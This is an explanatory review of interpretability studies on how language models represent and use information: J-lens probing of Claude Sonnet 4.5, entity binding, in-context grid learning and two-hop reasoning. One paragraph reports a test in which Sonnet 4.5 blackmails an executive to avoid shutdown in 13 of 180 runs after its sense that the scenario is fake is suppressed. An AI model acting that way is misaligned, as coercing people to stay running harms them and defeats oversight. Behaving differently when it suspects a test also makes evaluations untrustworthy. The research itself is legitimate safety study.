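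Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers, so the evidence for flexible use is strong for some concepts and absent for others. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

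### Splitting a concept in two

A successful swap shows that changing the J-lens directions is enough to change an answer, but changing the rest of the activation might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept without the lens, then split it into its J-space component and the remainder.

To test verbal report, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, saved the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of this difference, built from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space component or the remainder, and scaled both changes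 to the same size.

The test of reasoning used 90 two-step questions. Each intermediate's representation was the average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways, minus the average for all the intermediates. In this test, the J-space component, built from 25 vectors, accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a choice: new item in the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
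|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row covers an indirect route. Changing the remainder at one layer can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. To block this route, the researchers recorded the relevant J-space values in an ordinary run and held them fixed while swapping the remainder. This removed most of the remainder's effect on reasoning and all of its effect on naming.

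The naming result follows partly from the method. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is constructed to make the model more likely to say "Rugby", so we would expect a component built from such vectors to change which sport the model names. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never writes the intermediate step.

Holding the J-space fixed keeps the original intermediate there while the remainder encodes a different one. A model that can use both but gives more weight to the J-space would still give the original answer most of the time. The drop from 28% to 6% therefore shows that the J-space has more influence when the two conflict, but it is weaker evidence that the model cannot use the remainder at all.

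Another test of report is less circular than asking the model to name a sport. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, but not earlier. Across many concepts, adding the J-space component produced correct reports almost as often as adding the J-lens vectors themselves. Adding the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

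The two parts can also hold different information about the same text. In one experiment, researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that it was Python. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's J-lens score by several standard deviations. It moved a probe for that property, with the probe's J-space component removed, by no more than about one, whereas text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. The model also registered that a sentence was in the past tense without the label "past" becoming prominent in the J-space. The sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

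### Spanish, French and the length of a line

A model can use the same information through the J-space in some tasks and without it in others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language the text never named, with several tasks that depended on the language. They then swapped that language's J-lens vector with another language's at the question's tokens.

When the model read a Spanish passage and the swap replaced Spanish with French, it said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its answers also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and, for the currency used before the euro, from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish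 text.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all the tasks. The model therefore used this J-space representation to name the language but not to continue the text. To continue in Spanish, it must have gotten the language from somewhere else, most likely the passage itself. Every word of the passage is evidence of the language, and the swap was at the question's tokens, so the model still had a whole paragraph of Spanish to attend to and little need for a separate label.

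The experiment on line length avoids part of this problem, because no single word shows how long a line is. When a text has lines of a fixed width, a model has to count characters to break each line in the right place. Sonnet 4.5 did this well on eleven passages, with almost no numbers appearing in the J-lens lists. When asked how long the lines in one passage were, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lists at twenty positions in the prompt. A swap that turned forties into sixties changed the answer to "65".

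The model was also asked for the first letter of the number, which it could only give by working out the number and then spelling it. It answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. After the swap, it answered "S".

The same swap had no effect on line breaks, but this alone is weak evidence, since the J-space contained hardly any numbers to exchange. Their near absence is more informative. The J-lens can evidently detect line lengths in these passages, because it did so as soon as a question required them. The model must therefore have kept the count in another form while it was only breaking lines.

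Even within the J-space, the same concept can have different effects at different layers. In one experiment, the model read sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France vector in the lower part of the middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the vector in the upper part made "France" less likely in both cases. Across the 63 items tested, the J-space representation in the lower part was more important for avoiding the word than for saying it.

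The researchers also forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin its reply by choosing the option it had previously rejected, on questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-lens lists. In 88% of cases the model nevertheless argued for the option it had been made to choose, so if "BUT" reflected some kind of objection, the objection did not appear in the text.

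In another case, removing J-space content did change the model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 was acting as an email assistant in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens lists early in the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for these and similar words. In 71% of the ordinary runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the removal, this fell to 3%, and the model still refused on ethical grounds most of the time.

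### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, rather than the vectors for chosen words. To avoid simply deleting the answer, they kept the vectors for any token that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run. The light, medium and heavy versions of this procedure covered different ranges of layers.

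| Task | What the model has to do | Sonnet 4.5 after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | At or near its normal score |
| Odd one out | Find the item that doesn't belong | At or near its normal score |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | At or near its normal score |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | At or near its normal score |
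| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | At or near its normal score |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text with shifted letters | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Summaries | Summarise a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
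| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step questions | Work out an intermediate and use it | Near zero after heavy removal |

Performance on the five tasks in the upper part of the table held up even after heavy removal. Gurnee and colleagues take the pattern to mean that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. The table also fits a simpler division. The tasks where performance held up mostly required the model to choose between options or find an answer in the text, while the others required it to produce its own answer. MMLU and TriviaQA both draw on facts from training, and many MMLU questions take more than one step, yet of the two, only TriviaQA performance fell. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the TriviaQA result unless those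 questions were less simple than they look.

The difference between choosing and producing doesn't explain everything either. The removal changed the model's most likely next token on ordinary text far less than it changed answers to two-step questions, although the model was producing text in both cases. Where the prediction did change, the model had often needed to work something out from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the removal, it continued fluently with something more generic. These cases support the researchers' account, but they also show how hard it is to tell in advance whether a task is "automatic". The paper suggests that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but then the claim that they bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

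Removing J-space content also made Sonnet 4.5 write in a flatter and more mechanical style when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness. The same happened when it described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone after years of silence. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, and the result gives little evidence about whether the model was reporting on anything in its own activations.

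### An outside replication

Most of these experiments used Claude models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic released code for the J-lens and invited several experts to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He says that models store some intermediate results in a "cognitive space" while computing a token, and that the J-lens gives useful access to it.

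He was not convinced of all the paper's finer details, especially which layers the J-space occupies, its capacity and how its contents spread through the model. He suspects that some of the evidence on these points has other explanations or will not carry over to other models. The replication therefore supports the general result in a second family of models, but it doesn't show that Qwen would give the same 59% and 5%.

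Nanda had expected something like this to exist. A model that answers a question in several steps has to pass intermediate results between layers through the residual stream. If many parts of the model can produce the concept "basketball" and many others can use it, a single shared direction for it is efficient. But if only one part ever produces a piece of information and only one other part uses it, those two parts can use a format that no other part shares. This would explain why a line's character count isn't in the J-space until someone asks about it.

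He also reports preliminary results that go beyond the original paper. When Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the J-lens listed Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean", and these seemed to affect how the model handled the sentence. In practical work, he expects the J-lens to suggest hypotheses, but it will produce many false positives and may miss important things.

### What the lens leaves out

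The J-lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. If a model's vocabulary splits "photosynthesis" into several tokens, the lens can at best identify a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word and averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. They then adjusted these averages to bring out what distinguished each word from the others.

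Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which swapping the first tokens of their names could not do. Over 126 prompts, the J-lens was much worse at finding intermediates with longer names, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. However, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate.

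This limitation affects the experiments that split a concept in two. If a model has a direction for "photosynthesis" that no small set of J-lens vectors can approximate, the split assigns it to the remainder, even if the model can report it and reason with it. The J-space component may therefore omit some of the usable part of an activation. Another result also suggests this. In the lower part of the middle layers, the model amplified some directions from a sparse autoencoder (a method that learns its own set of directions from activations) even more strongly than it amplified J-lens vectors.

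Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, write in the external commentary that a model's concepts need not match the tokens in its vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", as well as many meaningless strings of punctuation. The model might have one direction for dogs, or separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

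A list of words also can't show which of them belong together. Suppose Ruth is allergic to nuts and another guest, Sam, is allergic to shellfish. The J-lens might list "Ruth", "Sam", "nuts" and "shellfish", and could give the same list if the allergies were swapped. To recommend a sauce for Ruth, the model needs the binding between Ruth and nuts. A researcher who finds all four words in the J-space still doesn't know whether the model has matched each guest to the right allergy.

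Butlin and colleagues accept that the J-lens finds a set of representations that models can report and use flexibly, but they also question whether these representations share a common mechanism. They might become usable through many unrelated mechanisms and have little in common except a tendency to promote words. The lens would still find them, because it selects for influence on output. The researchers did find attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content between positions, which Butlin and colleagues consider suggestive but inconclusive evidence of shared machinery.

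The J-lens also finds almost nothing in the first third of the model's layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian is a poor approximation across so many layers. If the approximation is poor, a fact could be in usable form well before the lens shows it.

How information gets into the J-space is the least understood part. Instructions clearly have an effect. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-lens lists. But mentioning a concept in the prompt worked almost as well as asking the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about the concept did little to keep it out. Describing the concept as irrelevant kept it out more effectively. Questions also affect what enters the J-space, as the line-length experiment shows,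 including questions that ask the model to name a property of a text instead of continuing it. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that responds to these differences, so nobody can predict whether a fact the model has read, such as Ruth's allergy, will be in the J-space when someone asks for a recipe.

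## Content encoded where the answer does not draw on it

A model can hold information about the same character at two positions in a text and use only one of them to answer a question. To say what Ruth can't eat, for example, it has to retrieve the binding between Ruth and nuts from the right position. A model can also encode how sixteen words are arranged in a grid and still fail at simple tasks that depend on the arrangement.

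### Linking Ruth to nuts

In an early account of binding, *How do language models bind entities in context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used causal interventions and found that models mark an entity and its attribute with matching vectors, which they called binding IDs. The activations at "Ruth" and "nuts" would carry one mark, and those at "Sam" and "shellfish" another. To answer a question about Ruth, the model looks for the allergy with the same mark as her name.

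Later studies of short lists suggested that the mark is mainly a position. The model registers that Ruth was in the first clause and fetches the allergy from there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this idea on lists of up to 20 clauses and found that models combine position with two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains a word from the question, such as "Ruth". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

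Models need the reflexive mechanism because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea. If someone asks who loves tea, the model therefore can't find the answer by searching for "tea" in the activation at "Tim". It has to get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else, then follow it.

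To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers patched activations between pairs of texts for which each mechanism would give a different answer. One text reads: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other reads: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the activation at the last token of the Ann question into the run with the Tim question, just before the layers that retrieve the answer.

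| What the copied activation specifies | Mechanism | Answer to the Tim question after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The second clause | Positional | jam |
| The clause about Ann | Lexical | ale |
| The word "pie" | Reflexive | pie |

The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied activation already contained the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed Ann's food to "cod", which didn't appear in the Tim text. After the same patch, the model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation one layer later, after retrieval. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the Tim text.

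With 20 clauses, position almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby clauses, so the model still represented position approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms stayed precise and took over much of position's role in determining the answer. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was at the end of its clause, and the reflexive one when it was at the beginning. The pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

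Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for Gemma 2 2B that adds the three mechanisms together. Its predictions of the model's answers after such patches scored 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every candidate the same probability.

They also put filler sentences between the clauses. As the text grew to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first clause. If Ruth is the seventh of 20 guests in a long message, a model that has to rely on position may therefore give her the allergy of the sixth or eighth.

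### The same trait in two slots

A model also copies information about one person to the tokens that describe the next. If the sentence about Sam follows the one about Ruth, the activations at Sam's sentence may also encode Ruth's allergy. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated what models use these copies for.

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 10,000 prompts that each described eight fictional characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The researchers saved the activation from layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence.

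An ordinary linear probe looks for each trait along one direction. It would do badly if the model used one direction for "this character is patient" and another for "the previous character was patient". The researchers therefore built a multi-slot probe, which contains several linear classifiers, or slots. For each character, a router decides from the activation how much weight to give each slot:

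P(traits) = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + … + α_K W_K h)

Here h is the activation, W_k h gives slot k's scores for the 15 traits, and the α's are the router's weights, which sum to one. At every full stop, the probe has to predict the trait of each character described so far. The researchers trained the slots and routers together without specifying what any slot was for.

The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two, and 56.3% with four. These scores look low because most predictions concern characters from much earlier in the text. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 are about the current character and 28 are about the one before. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46%.

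The results for individual characters fit this arithmetic. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one and much lower for those further back. The exception was the first character in the list, whose trait stayed readable throughout. The routers consistently used one slot for the current character and another for the previous one. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model encodes the same trait in largely different directions depending on which of the two characters has it. Adding a second slot helped about as much in Llama 3.3 70B, raising accuracy from 29.7% to 46.6%.

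### Which questions use which slot

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to lists with one short sentence per character, such as "Alice is tall" and "Bob is cool". One list described Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, in that order, and they asked the model who came after Alice. They then swapped Alice and Carol to make a second list, which changed the right answer from Bob to David. When they copied only the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first, the model's answer shifted from Bob towards David. The text of those two sentences was the same in both lists, so the shift must have come from the information their activations carried about the preceding character.

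They ran three more tests on lists like this one, with 200 trials each:

| Question to the model | Effect of changing the character's own tokens | Effect of changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Answer shifts | Answer shifts |
| Do any adjacent characters have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Answer shifts |
| Is any character tall? | Answer shifts | Almost none |
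| What is the tall character's name? | Answer shifts | Almost none |

For the question about opposites, the researchers added a direction representing "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" in Bob's sentence. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. The effect appeared only when they changed the input to the feed-forward blocks, which suggests that those blocks compare the two traits.

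But the model seems to ignore the same slot when asked a direct factual question. In the test of whether anyone was tall, the model saw a list in which Alice was funny. Copying in Alice's tokens from a list where she was tall made the model more likely to say yes. Copying in Bob's tokens from that second list, which should encode that the previous character is tall, had almost no effect.

This is stronger evidence than most negative results of its kind because a single tall character is enough for a "yes", so the copy at Bob's tokens didn't have to outweigh anything at Alice's. The test with names is less clear because the original traits remained at Alice's and Carol's own tokens, and the model may have used both sources but relied more on the original traits.

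The probe results came from long descriptions, so they don't prove that a probe could find Alice's height at Bob's tokens in these short lists. A probe probably could, though, because the directions in the test of opposites came from averages over 1,000 similar lists and had the predicted effect.

In the dinner conversation, a probe might detect Ruth's nut allergy in the activations at Sam's sentence. A researcher could wrongly attribute the allergy to Sam. Even if she attributed it to Ruth, she would have found a copy of this information that the model probably doesn't use when asked who is allergic to nuts.

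### Two links on one word

Usually this limitation does no harm, because the model can go back to Ruth's sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey came up with sentences where that wouldn't work, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" belongs to two relationships, Alice preparing it and Bob consuming it, and neither is complete until the model reaches that word.

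The model then had to finish a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares" without reasoning first. Each question had two possible answers, and over 400 questions Qwen3-32B barely beat the 50% expected from guessing. Much larger open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also made frequent mistakes. Even 75% would not show that a model had understood the sentences, because it could get that score by storing one relationship per object and guessing the other.

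Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models at the time, succeeded most consistently. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also struggled, so the difference is not simply between open and commercial models. Within each family, the more capable model did better.

Most models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the four facts in four separate sentences. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where a model can store one relationship at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". This supports the idea that the difficulty comes from storing two relationships at one token. However, the difficult sentences also have a rarer structure, with a verb separated from its object by several words, so some of the errors may be parsing errors.

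It is unclear how the best models manage. They may compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, keep each pair in its own slot, or store one relationship at "food" and the other at the full stop after it. Models that can reason in writing may avoid the problem by first splitting the sentence in two.

### Learning a grid from a random walk

In the binding experiments, the text states every fact directly. Lepori and colleagues instead studied information that a model has to infer from many small clues. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a square grid or along a line, but never showed the model the arrangement. For a grid, the model saw a random walk, which is a long sequence of words where each word is a neighbour of the one before. For a line, it saw randomly chosen pairs of neighbours.

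The researchers wanted to know whether the activations came to mirror the layout. For each word, they averaged its activations at one layer over a window of 50 steps or pairs, which gives one vector h_i per word. They then computed two measures. Dirichlet energy compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all words:

energy = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the energy falls as neighbours move closer together. Distance correlation is the correlation between how far apart two words are in the activations and how many steps separate them in the layout. It captures more of the layout because it also includes pairs of words that are not neighbours.

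The energy generally fell and the correlation rose as the walk got longer in three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 13B, confirming a 2025 finding by Park and colleagues. In some cases the pattern appeared early and then degraded, so the researchers used the walk length with the highest correlation for each model and layout.

They then asked the models for a valid next word. In the prefilled condition, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. Only a short stretch of instructions and formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. All four models reliably gave valid words in the prefilled condition, but this short separation was enough to make them struggle in the instruction condition.

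The activations mirrored the layout about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the instruction condition, so they don't explain the difference. Extending the walk to 1,500 tokens didn't help.

### Using the grid for something else

The researchers call their harder task adaptive world modeling. After the walk, the model is given up to ten pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, such as "move two squares down", and has to apply the rule to a new word. Because the words are arbitrary, the model can infer the rule only from their locations.

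When the rule is to move one square, a model can do fairly well without understanding it, because the answer is always a neighbour of the word in the question and the walk shows which words are neighbours. Picking a neighbour at random gives the right answer 52–53% of the time on lines and 31–33% on grids.

The open models did poorly overall. Their best grid results came on the 4-by-4 grid, where they scored about 40% for both the one-square and the two-square rule. For the one-square rule, this is only slightly better than picking a random neighbour.

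The 40% result on the two-square task is weak evidence that the models were using the grid. The right answer never appears next to the question word in the walk, but another shortcut is possible. A 4-by-4 grid has only eight pairs of words that are two squares apart vertically, and the prompt gives six of them as examples, which use up 12 of the 16 words. If a model avoids those words and the word in the question, only three candidates remain, and a random guess among them is right a third of the time. It isn't known whether the models did anything like this.

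When Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word in the prompt, accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. Those models could evidently learn the rule from the examples, so their difficulty was in getting the layout from the walk.

Another measurement compared activations for the same words in the walk and in the examples. The activations mirrored the grid less well in the examples, so the model had carried only part of the layout over from the walk to the positions where it had to work out the rule.

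Commercial models that reason in writing before they answer did somewhat better. On walks of 1,500 tokens or 1,500 pairs, several of the four models tested (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had some success with lines, but accuracy on grids collapsed. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt described the grid outright.

The researchers couldn't inspect the two Gemini models' activations, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. This was a lenient test, because it didn't require the models to give the position of any word.

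Most of the commercial models were good at giving a valid next word, especially on grids, even though they failed to apply the rule there. Written reasoning didn't help consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may handle grids better.

### Whether there is a map at all

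Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models learn the layout but make little use of it. The models might also do poorly because they don't connect the examples with the walk. To test this, the researchers put three complete rounds in one prompt, each with a 500-word walk and three examples, before asking the question. The layout and the rule were the same in every round, but the models still did poorly.

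The commercial models also received a more direct hint. The prompt gave the size of the grid and explained that the examples mapped positions to positions. Accuracy improved but was still not perfect. Because the hint gave two pieces of information at once, the improvement doesn't show how much of the problem was a failure to connect the two parts of the prompt.

A more serious objection is that the models may never have learned a map. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the models can continue the walk with a much simpler rule, which is to predict "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. Every word that followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so this rule always produces a valid step.

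Two kinds of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, carry out this rule. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads then use that information to find where the current word appeared earlier and retrieve the word that followed it.

Arditi tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. After a long walk on a 4-by-4 grid, the model put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced that share to about 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

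Copying could also produce the grid pattern in the activations. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the activation for "apple" contains "apple" plus a blend of all the words around it. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors:

new vector for word i = e_i + the average of e_j over its neighbours j

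The original vectors e_i had no pattern, but after this single step, the new vectors formed a clear grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. In Llama itself, disabling the previous-token heads disrupted the grid, but disabling the induction heads did not. The explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads are active from the start, while the grid becomes visible only late in a long walk.

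The argument would also explain several results from Lepori and colleagues. In the prefilled condition, the model has just read the last word of the walk, so it can copy what followed that word earlier. In the instruction condition, it has just read a formatting token. Copying neighbours gives some correct answers when the rule is to move one square, but doesn't help when the rule is to move two. Copying would also explain why commercial models could continue a walk on a grid but fail to apply a rule to it.

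### Attempts to separate the map from the copying

If the grid pattern is only a by-product, removing it should not make the model's predictions worse. Jack Ransome (2026) tested this in the same model in the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. He found the three directions that best captured the grid over ten repetitions and removed them from the activations. The probability the model gave to valid next words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no effect.

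The pattern therefore seems to be partly causal, but the result has a simpler explanation. The directions come from differences between the average activations of the 16 words, so they probably also help the model tell the words apart. Removing them could make the current word harder to recognise, which would harm copying as much as reading a map, and removing random directions doesn't control for this.

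In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a mixture of walks through two layouts of the same 16 words, a grid and a ring. When the mixture was even, the model's activations showed both layouts, each in its own set of directions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend, and that the model therefore combines copying with a representation of the overall structure.

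Their patching experiments are less convincing. They copied the activation at the final position from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended on the same word, and the model then favoured that word's neighbours in the grid. The effect was strongest in late layers, where the activation already contains most of the model's prediction. It extended to neighbours that never appeared together in the ring prompt, but those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, and the patch could have carried the prediction over.

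Steering gives better evidence. The researchers averaged the difference between activations for grid and ring walks and added this direction, at five times its normal size, to new ring prompts. It shifted the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. Because the direction is an average over many prompts, it is less likely to carry one prompt's prediction. However, it had much less effect on pairs missing from the ring walk, which would best distinguish a map from copying.

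One of their measurements also fits poorly with their account. Their version of Dirichlet energy should fall as the activations come to mirror the layout, but it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports an apparently closer connection between geometry and prediction. In walks on a 6-by-6 grid, the path traced by successive activations became straighter as the model gave higher scores to valid neighbours, with a correlation of 0.99. But this correlation comes from five context lengths between 64 and 1,024 tokens, and almost any two quantities that grow steadily with context would correlate strongly.

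There is good evidence that the model uses information about which words are neighbours to continue the walk, but little evidence that it uses a map of the whole grid for anything. "Inert" may be too strong a description of the failures in the other tasks, because Lepori and colleagues inferred it from wrong answers and weaker patterns in the activations. They did not change the activations to see whether the answers stayed the same.

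It may also be misleading to say that the model has a map it can't use. Researchers measure the grid by averaging each word's activations over many positions and then comparing all 16 averages, so the grid may not exist at any single position where a later layer could read it. Each activation may contain only a word and the word before it. In that case, to find the word two squares below "apple", the model would have to combine several such pairs in the right order.

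### The same question about images

A similar gap may exist in vision-language models, which use an image encoder to turn a picture into vectors and a language model to answer questions about it. These models sometimes fail at simple tasks such as recognising basic shapes. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that some of these failures arise in the language model, even when the encoder has represented the image well enough for the task.

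*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on versions of the pictures altered to reverse the right answer. Many models gave the same answer to both, probably because they had learned the usual answer to a famous illusion. But the paper also lists low image resolution and tangled visual representations among the likely causes of such errors. To show that a model had the right information and didn't use it, researchers would also need to decode the change from the vectors the language model received.

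## Results computed too late in the layers

A model can fail to use information at the right position if that information appears there only after the layers that would use it have run.

### A fixed number of steps

Since each layer can read only what lower layers produced, a model with L layers can do at most L layers' worth of work in sequence before it chooses the next token:

longest path into layer *l* = 1 + longest path into layer *l* − 1

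A path can move between positions through attention, but each move also takes it up one layer. In Llama-3-70B, no path to the answer passes through more than 80 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000.

A longer text lets a model do more work in parallel. A model can look up the ingredients of twenty sauces at once, because no lookup depends on another. A chain in which each lookup needs the previous result is harder, though some chains can be shortened. To find where a list of moves on an open grid ends, a model could in principle add the moves in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on, which takes far fewer rounds of addition than there are moves.

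The number of layers therefore sets only an upper limit on latent reasoning, which stays within the activations, and nobody knows how many steps of ordinary reasoning fit within that limit. A model can exceed it only by writing out its reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) cite proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems without writing out intermediate steps, but add that it is unclear how much this matters for frontier models with over a hundred layers.

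### Two hops through the stack

Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The answer is Yoko Ono, and the intermediate result is John Lennon, whom researchers call the bridge entity. The model first has to retrieve Lennon at the word "Imagine". It then has to carry this result to the last word, "is", and look up Lennon's spouse there.

Both facts come from the weights, and earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in the feed-forward blocks of a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about Lennon's marriage is stored in layer 10 but the activations don't represent Lennon until layer 20, the computation has already passed the layer where the answer could have been retrieved.

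Biran, Gottesman and colleagues traced this process in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that each model could answer without linking the two facts. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of *Imagine* is". This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions per model. To study failures, they sampled 202 to 595 questions per model that the model got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own.

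Patchscopes reads the activations by copying a vector into a separate prompt and letting the model continue. The prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, whose vector is replaced with the one from "Imagine". If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector counts as encoding Lennon.

When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 27 on average and the answer at layer 31. When it failed, the averages were 29 and 36. The bridge entity also appeared later in failures in three of the other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two. These averages include only the questions where Patchscopes found the entity.

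In half of Llama 3 70B's failures, Patchscopes found the right answer at the last token with an average of 44 layers still to go, so a shortage of layers doesn't seem to explain these failures. The model may have had the answer and lost it. But Patchscopes runs the vector through the model's layers a second time, so part of the second hop may have happened during that run.

### Sending a vector back down

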